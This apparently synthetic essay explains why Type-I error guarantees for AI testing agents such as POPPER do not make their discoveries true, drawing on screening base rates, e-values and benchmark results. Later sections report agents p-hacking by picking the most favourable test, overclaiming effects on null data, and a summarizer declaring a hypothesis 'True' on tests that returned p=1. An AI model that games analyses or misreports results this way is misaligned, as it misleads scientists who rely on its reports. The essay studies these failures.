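# Why controlling Type-I error does not make automated discoveries true

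## Rejections, discoveries and error rates

A statistical hypothesis test is a procedure for judging whether data are too unusual to fit a default assumption, usually that some effect does not exist. Medicine, psychology, genetics and the web industry use these tests to tell findings from noise. For most of the method's history, a person thought of the hypothesis, picked the test and read the result. In the past few years, AI agents, programs that use a large language model (LLM) to plan a task and carry it out with software tools, have taken over some or all of this work. A testing agent is an AI system that chooses or receives hypotheses, designs and runs statistical tests, and reports which default assumptions it rejects.

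Some testing agents come with a mathematical guarantee that when no effect exists, they will announce one no more than, say, 5% of the time. The share of announced effects that are real can still be 90%, 30% or zero, so the guarantee does not mean that at least 95% of them are real, though it is easily read that way. Explaining why requires a few terms from the theory of testing.

### From hypothesis to verdict

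Suppose an online shop hypothesizes that a green checkout button leads to more purchases than its current blue one. A testing agent first turns this into a null hypothesis (or "null"), a statement that data can contradict. Here the null is that visitors buy at the same rate whichever button they see. The shop's software then shows each visitor one of the two buttons at random. After a week, 500 of the 10,000 visitors with the blue button have bought something, compared with 570 of the 10,000 with the green one. The agent runs a standard test comparing the two proportions and gets a p-value of about 0.028. This is below the threshold of 0.05 that the shop set before the experiment, so the agent rejects the null and reports that the green button sells more.

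Web companies call this an A/B test, and agents already help run them. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built at Meta. Its language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, deterministic code computes every number in its report's tables and figures, and people decide whether to launch a change.

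Research agents cover more of the research process. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proposes a hypothesis based on its earlier findings, tests it by querying sub-agents for coding, data analysis and literature search, and adds the results to a memory that shapes the next hypothesis. Between rounds, a scientist can choose or rewrite the hypothesis, or let the system pursue its own. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system in which one agent designs an experiment and another runs it and returns a p-value. POPPER combines several such results using e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

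### The vocabulary of a single test

The null is the statement a test tries to reject, usually that there is no effect or association. Huang and colleagues consider the hypothesis that the gene VAV1 regulates production of the immune protein IL2, and their null is that it does not. A null can usually be true in many ways. The shop's null is true if 1% of visitors buy with each button, or if 5% do, or 20%.

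A p-value measures how badly the data fit the null. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. For the shop, this means that if the buttons made no difference, a gap of at least 0.7 percentage points in either direction would turn up in about 28 of every 1,000 such experiments.

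The "specified statistical model" includes every assumption used to calculate the p-value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the p-value tests all of these assumptions together, not only the null. Other assumptions include that visitors were randomly assigned and that nobody selected the result because its p-value was small. Daley and colleagues report a metric that looked anomalous because of double-counting on days when experiment versions rotated, and an error like that could produce a tiny p-value even when the null is true.

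A test rejects the null hypothesis when the data would be too unlikely if the null were true. The rejection can be wrong, and it is a true discovery only if the null is false.

The Type-I error rate is the probability of rejecting a null when that null is true. Since a null covers many states of the world, Huang and colleagues define the rate as the highest such probability across all of them. The significance level, written α, is the limit that the experimenter chooses for this rate. Under a true null, a valid p-value falls at or below any threshold *t* with probability at most *t*. An experimenter who rejects whenever the p-value is at or below α will therefore reject a true null with probability at most α. The experimenter has to fix α in advance, whereas the p-value is unknown until someone computes it from the data. Greenland and colleagues call the difference between α and the p-value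 profound. In practice, it means that the shop's p-value of 0.028 does not lower its error rate to 2.8%.

Power is the probability of rejecting a null when it is false. It depends on the effect size and the amount of data. Suppose the green button truly lifts the purchase rate from 5.0% to 5.7%. With 10,000 visitors per button, the shop's test has about 59% power, so it would miss this improvement in roughly four experiments out of ten. With 20,000 per button, the power rises to about 88%.

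Low power is one reason why failing to reject a null hypothesis is poor evidence that it is true. Queen and colleagues compared a star classifier built by their system with one from Kosmos, another research agent. Their system's classifier scored 1.11 percentage points higher, with a p-value of 0.194. This result does not reject the null that the two classifiers are equally accurate, but their accuracy may well differ.

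### Many tests at once

Agents seldom stop at one test. Suppose the shop's agent tries 1,000 changes to the site, of which 100 truly affect purchases, and tests each at an α of 0.05 with a power of 80%. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, tabulated the possible outcomes of *m* tests, of which *m*₀ have a true null. The table below uses their letters, with the shop's average results in brackets.

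| | Not rejected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null true | *U* (855) | *V* (45) | *m*₀ (900) |
| Null false | *T* (20) | *S* (80) | *m* − *m*₀ (100) |
| Total | *m* − *R* (875) | *R* (125) | *m* (1,000) |

The quantities that matter for judging an agent's output all come from this table:

- False rejections, *V*: true nulls that the tests rejected (45).
- All rejections, *R*: false rejections plus the true discoveries, *S* (125).
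- Base rate, π: the share of tested hypotheses whose null is false, (*m* − *m*₀)/*m* (10%).
- False discovery proportion: *V*/*R* in one run, counted as 0 if there are no rejections (36%).
- False discovery rate (FDR): the average of that proportion over repeated runs (about 36%).
- Family-wise error rate: the probability that *V* is at least 1 (practically 100%).
- Share of true discoveries, or positive predictive value (PPV): the probability that a rejected null is false (64%).

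The family-wise error rate rises quickly with the number of tests. With 20 independent tests of true nulls, each at the 0.05 level, it is above 64%.

The shop sees only the bottom row of the table. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that *R* is observable while *U*, *V*, *S* and *T* are not, and this remains so after all the data are in. The agent's log would show 125 rejections, but not that 45 of them are false or which ones.

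The Type-I error rate is a share of the top row, where 45 of the 900 true nulls were rejected, or 5%, as designed. The false discovery proportion is a share of the "Rejected" column, where the same 45 make up 36% of the 125 rejections. The shop limited the first rate by choosing α, but someone deciding whether to believe the agent's report needs the second.

### Two probabilities that look alike

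The Type-I error rate is P(reject | null true), where the vertical bar means "given". A reader of results wants to know P(null true | reject). People often confuse the two.

Screening for rare diseases shows how far apart they can lie. Between 2023 and 2025 a programme in Isfahan Province, Iran, tested newborns' blood for 50 metabolic disorders. Mohajeri, Safaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Expanded newborn screening for inborn errors of metabolism in Isfahan Province*, report that 71,004 babies went through it, that the first analysis flagged 523 as suspect, and that follow-up confirmed a disorder in 48. Treat "this baby is healthy" as the null and a flag as a rejection. The programme wrongly flagged 475 of about 70,950 healthy babies, or 0.7%, which would be an excellent Type-I error rate. Yet 475 of the 523 flags, or 91%, were false alarms. (The count is slightly rough: the team left out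 infants without a confirmatory result, so a few of the 475 may in truth have been ill.)

Healthy babies outnumbered affected ones by almost 1,500 to one. The test was not a bad one and wrongly flagged only a very small fraction of the healthy babies, but that fraction still came to ten times the total number of affected babies. On these figures, a flagged baby is probably healthy. Parents who hear that the test wrongly flags fewer than one healthy baby in a hundred, and conclude that their own flagged baby is 99% certain to be ill, have confused the probability that a healthy baby is flagged with the probability that a flagged baby is healthy.

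The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of the same problem in *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022), a notice about tests that look for fetal DNA in a pregnant person's blood. In published studies, about 90% of positive results for Down syndrome were correct, compared with about 2% to 30% for the far rarer disorders caused by microdeletions, which are small missing pieces of a chromosome. The FDA issued the notice after reports that some people had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone.

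Training does not reliably protect against the mistake. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among 100,000 people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 who are not, so a positive result means illness about 9% of the time. Doctors often answer 99% to problems of this kind. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, earlier experiments found that doctors got the calculation right in only about 10% of cases when given the figures as conditional probabilities.

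When a test uses a 0.05 threshold, the 5% is how often it would reject over very many uses in which the null is true. Scientists sometimes misread it as the probability that a single rejection is mistaken. Greenland and colleagues point out that if the null is true and you reject it, your chance of being wrong is 100%.

People misread p-values in the same way. According to the American Statistical Association's statement, a p-value does not measure the probability that the studied hypothesis is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data. It describes how the data relate to a hypothetical explanation, not how likely that explanation is. It also does not measure the size or importance of an effect, since with enough data any difference, however trivial, can yield a small p-value. The statement adds that a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, is only weak evidence against the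 null, which is much less than most people take "significant" to mean. The shop's p-value of 0.028 is not far from 0.05.

### Thousands of tests overnight

Statisticians were complaining about this decades before anyone built a testing agent, but agents run many more tests. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a hypothetical automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses in a night. At an α of 0.05, about 100 of them will come out significant by chance if none of the effects exist. A student who runs one experiment a year has the same error rate per test, but would need 20 years of studying non-existent effects, on average, to produce a single false rejection.

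Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that the time and expertise an analysis required used to keep the volume of claims at least partly manageable for reviewers, and that this limit disappears as the effort needed for one more analysis approaches zero. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), analyses that used to take weeks now take minutes. Daley and colleagues found that people at Meta can request a new metric, subgroup or time window and get an answer in seconds, and every such look is another chance of a false positive. The hypotheses may also be weaker. Huang and colleagues note that those written by language models vary greatly in plausibility and are too numerous for people to check by hand.

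*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds that these systems now routinely run formal tests and report significance, but mostly lack software to check whether a test suits the question, has enough power and accounts for the number of other tests. A typical system also keeps no record of the comparisons it tried and dropped, so readers don't know *m*, the number of tests, either. According to the American Statistical Association, no one can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing at least how many analyses were run, which ones, and how the reported ones were selected.

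## What an agent's error guarantee promises

Huang and colleagues proved that POPPER rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α, even though its agents choose which experiments to run. The proof is correct, but it relies on assumptions about how language models behave, so experiments are needed to test whether the limit holds in practice.

### One round, from a sentence to a number

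A user gives POPPER a value of α and a hypothesis in plain English, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of the immune protein IL-2. No table of data can test that hypothesis directly, so POPPER tests consequences of its null. In the talk *POPPER*, Jin (2025), one of the system's lead authors, gives an example about the gene LRRC32 and ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. If LRRC32 is not a drug target for the disease, it should not be unusually active in the cell types involved in the disease. Researchers can check this with measurements of gene activity.

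Each check is one round of POPPER:

1. The design agent, a language model, proposes a sub-hypothesis with its own null and a way to test it. It sees the main hypothesis, the earlier tests with their p-values, and a description of the available tables (mostly column names), but not the data themselves. It then criticizes and revises its proposal.
2. A separate call to a language model, the relevance checker, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1.0. POPPER discards proposals that score too low. In the published runs, a score of 0.6 failed and 0.8 passed.
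3. The execution agent writes and runs Python code on the data, chooses a statistical test and returns a p-value, *p*.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value with the formula *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
5. POPPER multiplies this e-value by those of the earlier rounds. If the product is at least 1/α, it rejects the null of the main hypothesis. Otherwise it starts another round, until it reaches a set maximum.

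The conversion looks odd but is easy to check. With κ = 0.5, the value that reproduces the published runs, the formula becomes *e* = 1/(2√*p*):

| p-value | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-value | 0.5 | 1 | 2.24 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

A p-value below 0.25 increases the product, and one above 0.25 shrinks it. Under a true null, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is the area under the curve κ*p*^(κ−1) from 0 to 1. This area is 1 for every κ, which satisfies the definition of an e-value. If the p-value tends to come out too large, the average is lower.

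The conversion makes each test much less sensitive. At an α of 0.1, an ordinary test rejects when the p-value is 0.1 or less, whereas POPPER needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reject after a single round. In return, POPPER can combine several rounds without fixing their number in advance. Fisher's method, the classical way of combining p-values, requires the tests to be independent and their number not to depend on the results.

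POPPER has the language model produce a p-value, then converts it to an e-value. Jin reports that POPPER does this because the models of the time were good at producing valid p-values but bad at producing e-values directly.

### Why the errors stay below α

Testing a hypothesis with e-values is like a gambler starting with $1 and staking the whole fortune on every round, where the e-value is the payout per dollar staked. If the null is true, each dollar pays back at most $1 on average, so the gambler cannot expect to leave with more than $1, even when choosing each bet after seeing the earlier results and quitting at any moment. Since nobody can finish with less than nothing, at most one gambler in ten can leave with $10 or more, because otherwise the average would exceed $1. With an α of 0.1, POPPER rejects the null only when the fortune reaches $10.

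Let *E*ᵢ be the product of the first *i* e-values, with *E*₀ = 1. Under the null, given everything that happened before round *i*, the expected value of *E*ᵢ is *E*ᵢ₋₁ times the expected value of *e*ᵢ, and therefore at most *E*ᵢ₋₁. This makes the sequence a supermartingale. By Doob's optional stopping theorem, *E*, the product when POPPER stops, has an expected value of at most 1. Because *E* is also non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

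All of this depends on three assumptions, which Huang and colleagues state explicitly.

*Implication* means that if the main null is true, the null of every sub-hypothesis is true. If ZAP70 has no influence on IL-2 but the agent tests a sub-hypothesis that is true for another reason, the test will tend to return small p-values, and the product will grow even though the main null is true.

*Sequential information* means that each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given all the data the agents have already used. It also requires that the language models' training did not depend on the data under test.

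*Optional stopping* means the decision to stop depends only on data already used. An agent would break this rule if it looked at the next result before deciding whether to count it.

Optional stopping is the easiest of the three to handle because POPPER's stopping rule is a fixed comparison in code. The other two depend on what the models do.

POPPER relies on the design agent's self-criticism and the relevance checker to ensure that the main null implies each sub-null. The checker's instructions, which Huang and colleagues print in full, cover strength of evidence, connection to the mechanism and predictive value, but not whether the sub-null must hold whenever the main null does. The design agent is asked that question but answers it inconsistently. In a run on the gene RAB39A, it correctly dropped a test of whether the gene is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere, because a gene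 with no role in IL-2 production could be active there for other reasons. In a run on another gene, LCP2, it proposed the same kind of test and judged it valid, and the checker scored it 0.8. This test returned a p-value of about 0.00008 and raised the product from 0.41 to 22.7, so it alone decided the result for LCP2.

Three authors also rated 90 proposed tests by hand. They rated 77% strongly relevant, while the checker rated 85% strongly relevant, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.55. However, the raters used the checker's rubric, so the comparison measures agreement about relevance and leaves implication largely untested.

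The design agent's restricted view of the tables helps with sequential information, since it keeps the agent from choosing a table for its promising numbers. Jin adds the condition that data should not be reused, but in the published run on the gene GRAP2, all four tests use one table of gene activity in human tissues. Three of them measure nearly the same thing, the correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2. One measures it directly, one adjusts for a gene that is active everywhere, and one compares it with the correlations of randomly chosen genes. Their p-values were 0.031, 0.028 and 0.056, and the other test gave 0.183. After three rounds the product was 9.9, just short of the 10 that POPPER needed, and the last test, another on the same correlation, raised it to 20.9. GRAP2 does regulate IL-2 according to the laboratory data that Huang and colleagues use as their reference, so the verdict was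 right. But a correlation found in a table is likely to show up again in the same table, whether or not chance produced it, and the proof does not allow for that.

The requirement about training is hard to verify. POPPER's biological tables are public, and language models learn from papers that analyzed them. A model may have learned from those papers that two genes are associated and choose its test accordingly.

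### A run, recomputed

Huang and colleagues print the p-values and running products for ZAP70, so anyone can redo the arithmetic with κ = 0.5.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product | Product in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interactions between ZAP70 and proteins of the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlation of ZAP70 with IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
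| 3 | Variants that change ZAP70 activity and IL-2 pathway activity | none | 0.5 (or 1) | 1.33 (or 2.67) | none |
| 4 | Rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 (or 61.5) | 30.78 |

The result for round 4 depends on how POPPER counted round 3, for which the paper shows only a dash. The paper describes POPPER as recording a failed experiment and moving on, and its pseudocode leaves failed tests out of the product. Round 3 would then count as a factor of 1, and the final product would be 61.5. The printed value, 30.78, is half of that, apart from rounding in the last p-value. So POPPER must have counted the failed round as a p-value of 1, which gives a factor of 0.5.

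The LCP2 run shows how this can happen. The execution agent looked at a shortened list of gene names, wrongly concluded that LCP2 and IL-2 were missing from the table, and returned a p-value of 1 as the default for a test it could not perform. POPPER then halved the product. (In a later round the agent found LCP2 in the same table.)

Counting failures this way preserves the guarantee, because a fixed factor of 0.5 is a valid e-value and only makes rejection harder. It didn't change the decision for ZAP70, since both 30.7 and 61.5 are well above the threshold of 10. It does reduce power, because a true hypothesis needs extra evidence to offset each failed round.

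### How often POPPER was wrong

To measure Type-I errors, Huang and colleagues needed hypotheses whose nulls they knew to be true. As a negative control, they randomly shuffled the values within the columns of real datasets. This breaks any link between columns, so any rejection of a null on the shuffled data is an error. To measure power, they used the original data and hypotheses they had reason to believe.

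The evaluation used three sets of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench contains 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and engineering, and the team built an equal number of null cases. The other two sets concern which genes regulate IL-2 and which regulate interferon-gamma, another immune protein. Each has 20 positive cases, taken from a laboratory screen that switched genes on and off, and 50 null cases. The biological data consist of 22 tables with about 85 million records. POPPER ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with at most three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene sets. Every result is an average over five runs at an α of 0.1.

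The table gives the Type-I error rate and then the power, both in percent.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 / 63.8 | 8.2 / 58.0 | 8.5 / 59.1 |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4 / 61.0 | 34.0 / 89.7 | 30.0 / 71.7 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1 / 74.1 | 26.4 / 80.0 | 17.3 / 65.0 |
| POPPER with evidence estimated by the language model | 15.2 / 42.8 | 1.6 / 18.5 | 18.0 / 35.7 |
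| CodeGen (an agent that writes code) | 14.5 / 37.8 | 2.0 / 14.0 | 0.4 / 4.0 |
| ReAct (an agent that alternates reasoning and code) | 7.8 / 38.3 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| Self-Refine (CodeGen plus a critic) | 11.7 / 47.6 | 10.0 / 18.3 | 6.7 / 6.7 |

POPPER's error rates are close to the 10% limit, and its power is far above that of the general-purpose agents. ReAct made no false rejections on the gene sets, but it rejected almost nothing there, even in the true cases. Fisher's method found more true effects than POPPER but made two to three times as many errors as α allows. POPPER's 10.3% error rate on DiscoveryBench is slightly over the limit, but with a standard deviation of 2.0 points it is compatible with a true rate of 10%. Huang and colleagues count a method as controlled if α lies within one standard deviation of its measured rate, which is a lenient criterion.

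These rates are too high to confirm the theorem, though they appear to. If all three assumptions held, POPPER would make far fewer errors than α permits, because the conversion to e-values is so cautious. With valid p-values and κ = 0.5, the product reaches 10 within three rounds for about 1.0% of true nulls, and within five rounds for about 1.8%. The measured rates of 8% to 10% are roughly five to ten times higher. So some of the p-values must have been invalid, or some of the sub-nulls false, and the conversion was cautious enough to compensate. Reusing data could explain part of the excess. An agent that ran the identical test five times and multiplied the e-values would reject about 10% of true nulls, and with ten repetitions about 16%.

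The results for the altered versions of POPPER fit this reading. Removing the relevance checker raised the error rate on the IL-2 set to 34%. This changed only the quality of the sub-hypotheses, while the conversion, the multiplication and the threshold stayed the same.

The choice of language model matters even more, although the theorem is the same for all five models compared. When Huang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER rejected 78% of the true nulls on the IL-2 set and 83.5% of the false ones, so a rejection from that version is almost no evidence about the gene. Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had Type-I error rates between 9.6% and 14.7% on the two sets. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, did best at avoiding these errors, with rates of 9.1% on DiscoveryBench and 3.1% on IL-2, but its power on IL-2 was only 33.6%.

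Nine people with graduate training in computational biology also worked on a sample of the IL-2 tasks. Their error rate and power were similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster. The sample had only nine null cases, so a single mistake changes the error rate by 11 percentage points. That is too few cases to show that POPPER and the human experts are equally reliable.

Huang and colleagues then examined 128 runs that had reached the wrong conclusion, including missed effects as well as false rejections. They asked o1 to sort the causes and checked 30 of its labels by hand, agreeing with 93% of them. The most common cause, in 35.9% of the runs, was that the agent misread a p-value, either failing to notice that it was invalid or ignoring the assumptions behind it. The next most common causes were tests too weak to settle the matter (28.1%), tests that broke the implication (17.2%)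 and tests with faulty code or methods (8.6%). They found one case of invented data and no sign of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a small p-value.

In the RAB39A run, the agent set out to test whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits linked to IL-2. It instead tested whether those variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. They do, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, but that result has no bearing on IL-2. It raised the product to about a million. The other rounds, one of which gave a p-value of 1, might have diluted an ordinary error, but no plausible number of rounds with high p-values can bring a million back below 10.

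### Can newer agents compute a valid p-value?

These experiments are old for this field, and models have improved a great deal since. The theorem still requires a valid p-value in every round, so its guarantee covers newer agents only if they produce one each time.

Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Fisher-R1* with P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine, based on published papers and university teaching materials. Each task gives the agent a research question, a dataset and a description of the variables, but doesn't name a statistical method. The agent explores the data in R, a programming language for statistics, and returns a p-value and a decision at an α of 0.05. They reran the original analysis for each task to get the reference answer, and experts audited every task. The 222 hard tasks either require methods that need careful modeling,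 such as survival analysis, or contain planted problems such as outliers.

Miao and colleagues use two scores. The Raw score is how often the agent makes the same decision as the reference analysis. The Strict score also requires a similar p-value. To compare p-values, they convert each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from zero at which a normal distribution would give that two-sided p-value, and allow a difference of less than 0.5. This is fairly generous. If the reference p-value were 0.028, as in the online shop's button test, any p-value from about 0.007 to 0.05 would pass.

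| Model | Easy tasks, Raw | Easy tasks, Strict | Hard tasks, Raw | Hard tasks, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, made the right decision on 58% of the hard tasks, where random guessing would get 50%. Its p-value was close to the reference on fewer than a third of them. In one task, about whether tumors with more mutations also contain a larger share of cancer cells, it identified a few extreme outliers but still ran an ordinary linear regression. The outliers produced a highly significant result, while a test based on ranks, which outliers barely affect, did not reject the null.

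Fisher-R1 is the team's attempt to fix the problem through training. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model for programming, and wrote simulations to produce 8,642 practice tasks with known answers. The model first learned to imitate successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes, with 90% of the reward depending on how close its p-value was to the correct one. Fisher-R1 beats GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, but only by a few points. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version failed 213 of the 425 tasks, 78 because it specified the analysis badly and 65 because it mishandled flawed data.

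A low Strict score does not prove that the agent's p-value was invalid. Miao and colleagues accept that several methods may be defensible for the same question, and in one of their practice tasks two standard tests of the same data give p-values of 0.018 and 0.071. In POPPER, the first would multiply the evidence by 3.7 and the second by 1.9. P-Bench also does not measure a Type-I error rate, since its wrong answers include missed effects as well as false rejections. Still, we can't assume that an agent that gets four out of ten hard decisions wrong will produce the valid p-values that an error-control theorem requires.

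Other tests of recent agents do measure what happens when there is nothing to find, and the results depend heavily on how much freedom the agent has. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports

 on randomized experiments from which the researchers had removed the effect. In that study, eleven language models that had to fix each analysis before seeing the data reported an effect in 5.4% to 7.9% of cases, not far from the intended 5%.

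Agents given more freedom do worse. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, answer yes-or-no questions about eleven datasets, 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled copies. They saw it read too much into estimates that were not significant and choose the most favorable test, p-hacking that Huang and colleagues had not found in POPPER's logs.

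In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave each agent 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and asked whether it could forecast returns better than their historical average. In 110 of the samples no predictor worked, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported success in 34% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%, compared with 8% for a standard regression test. Liu had not told the agents how much evidence to require. When Liu added one sentence asking them to report success only if they would reject the null at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried, the rates fell to 3%, 0% and 1%.

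The agents also found fewer real predictors. In the samples with the strongest signal, detection dropped from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. Liu scored verdicts, not p-values, so the experiment does not show whether these agents would give POPPER valid inputs. It does show that new models can keep false positives rare when someone states the rule, but do not follow such a rule unprompted. Stating the rule in a prompt also does not guarantee a low error rate. For Opus, the data are compatible with a rate of up to 8%.

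### One hypothesis, and only if its null is true

Even if future agents meet all three assumptions perfectly, the theorem covers only one hypothesis at a time, and only the case in which its null is true. It does not give the probability that the null is true after POPPER has rejected it.

The guarantee also does not cover a whole batch of hypotheses. Huang and colleagues write in an appendix that controlling the Type-I error rate does not necessarily make the discoveries true, and that the problem is more pronounced when POPPER validates many hypotheses. One remedy is to divide α by the number of hypotheses, which limits the family-wise error rate. For 1,000 hypotheses and an α of 0.1, each product would have to reach 10,000 instead of 10. Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate. POPPER's final products are e-values, which an existing procedure could use to do this, but Huang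 and colleagues left it to future work.

The POPPER paper also advises caution in treating validated hypotheses as true discoveries to act upon, but POPPER's own reports are less careful. At the end of a run, a language model summarizes the results for a scientist and is instructed to conclude whether the hypothesis is "True" or "False". It answered "True" for RAB39A, the gene with the irrelevant p-value. It also answered "True" for LCP2, listing a strong correlation and significant protein interactions among its reasons, although both of those tests had returned a p-value of 1. If POPPER fails to reject the null, the model must answer "False". POPPER's power on the IL-2 set is 58%, so a scientist would get "False" for about four in ten of the genes that do regulate IL-2.

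## From a false null to a true claim

Suppose POPPER correctly rejects a null, so the two quantities it compared really are associated. The user's claim can still be false, because the test was about columns in a table and the claim is about the process that produced the data.

All the gene hypotheses that Huang and colleagues gave POPPER had the form "gene A regulates phenotype B", where a phenotype is an observable trait, such as how much IL-2 a cell produces. Suppose the only support for such a claim is that tissue samples in which gene A is more active also tend to show more of B. The null hypothesis was that gene A's activity and B are uncorrelated, and it is false.

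### What else a correlation can mean

The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) explained in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that a theory predicts an observation only together with other premises: theories about the measuring instruments, the assumption that other things are equal, and the assumption that the researchers did what they reported. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the theory or at least one of these premises is false.

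The null about gene A needs a bundle too. It follows from the claim being false only with some help:

If A does not regulate B, B does not influence A, nothing else drives both, and the measurements create no link of their own, then A and B are uncorrelated.

A correct rejection means that the conclusion on the right is false, so at least one premise on the left is also false. The scientist hopes it is the first premise, but the test cannot identify which premises are false.

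A gene's activity can be correlated with IL-2 even if the gene does not affect IL-2. IL-2 switches on genes in the cells it reaches, so it may be influencing the other gene. T cells, a type of immune cell, make most of the body's IL-2, so a tissue sample with many T cells will show more IL-2 and more activity in any gene that works mainly in T cells. The share of T cells is then a confounder, a third factor that moves both quantities. Correlations can also be measurement artifacts. If some samples decayed before anyone measured them, many genes will read low together in those samples. If a laboratory processed half the samples with one chemical kit and half with another, the genes that the second kit detects better will appear to rise and fall together, which biologists call a batch effect.

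Suppose gene A has no effect on B, but each has a correlation of 0.5 with the share of T cells. If nothing else links them, A and B will have a correlation of 0.25. With 200 samples, a standard test at the 0.05 level rejects the null of no correlation about 95% of the time. A typical p-value is 0.0003, which POPPER would convert into an e-value of about 27, enough on its own to pass the threshold of 10. The p-value is valid and rejecting the null is correct, but the claim that A affects B is false.

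Analysts can adjust for a confounder if they have thought of it and measured it. In the GRAP2 run, POPPER adjusted one of its correlations for a gene that is active everywhere. That adjustment helps control for differences in overall sample quality, but not for differences in the samples' share of T cells.

The online shop avoids this problem because its software assigned the buttons at random. Apart from chance, the two groups of visitors differ only in the button they saw, so if the button made no difference, their underlying purchase rates would be equal. The biological counterpart is a laboratory experiment that switches gene A off in some cells and measures B.

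POPPER relies on its relevance checker to catch tests that do not bear on the claim. The checker was more lenient than the human raters, and at least 8% of proposals passed the checker but not the raters. If 8% of the tests that POPPER runs are unsound in this way, about a third of five-test runs will contain at least one, and one can decide the result, as in the LCP2 run. The human ratings are also uncertain. The three raters' agreement on their first 20 proposals was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it reached 0.91 only after they had discussed their ratings.

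### The crud factor

Gene A is not unusual. Meehl wrote that in the social sciences, and arguably in biology, everything correlates to some extent with everything else, which he called the crud factor. *The regression trap*, an article about choosing targets for behavior-change programs, quotes a later definition by Orben and Lakens, in which causal structures connect all the variables in correlational data and so produce real, non-zero correlations among them.

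Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had seen this in a questionnaire that the University of Minnesota gave to 57,000 high-school seniors in 1966. They cross-tabulated every pair of 15 variables, including the father's occupation, birth order, religion and plans for college, and all 105 pairs were statistically significantly related. When they split leisure activities and school clubs into separate yes-or-no variables, they had 990 pairs, of which 92% were significant. In one comparison, 83% of Baptist children and 68% of Lutheran children said they enjoyed dancing.

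He insisted that these results are "not, I repeat, Type I errors". The nulls were false, and the tests correctly rejected them. A sample of 57,000 is large enough to detect very weak relationships. At that size, a correlation of 0.008 between two yes-or-no answers is significant at the 0.05 level, although it accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation.

To show how this affects theory testing, Meehl imagined an investigator who draws a theory at random from one pot and two personality measures, X and Y, from another. The investigator then pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between X and Y. Suppose the typical correlation between any two such measures is 0.30.

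1. The investigator splits the subjects at the median of X, with 37 people in each half, which was about the usual group size in the journals that Meehl looked through.
2. The two halves lie about 1.6 standard deviations apart on X, so they differ by 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations on Y.
3. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level detects a difference of this size about 64% of the time, if it looks in the right direction.
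4. The investigator chose the direction blindly, so it is right half the time. The theory therefore "succeeds" in about 32% of such studies.

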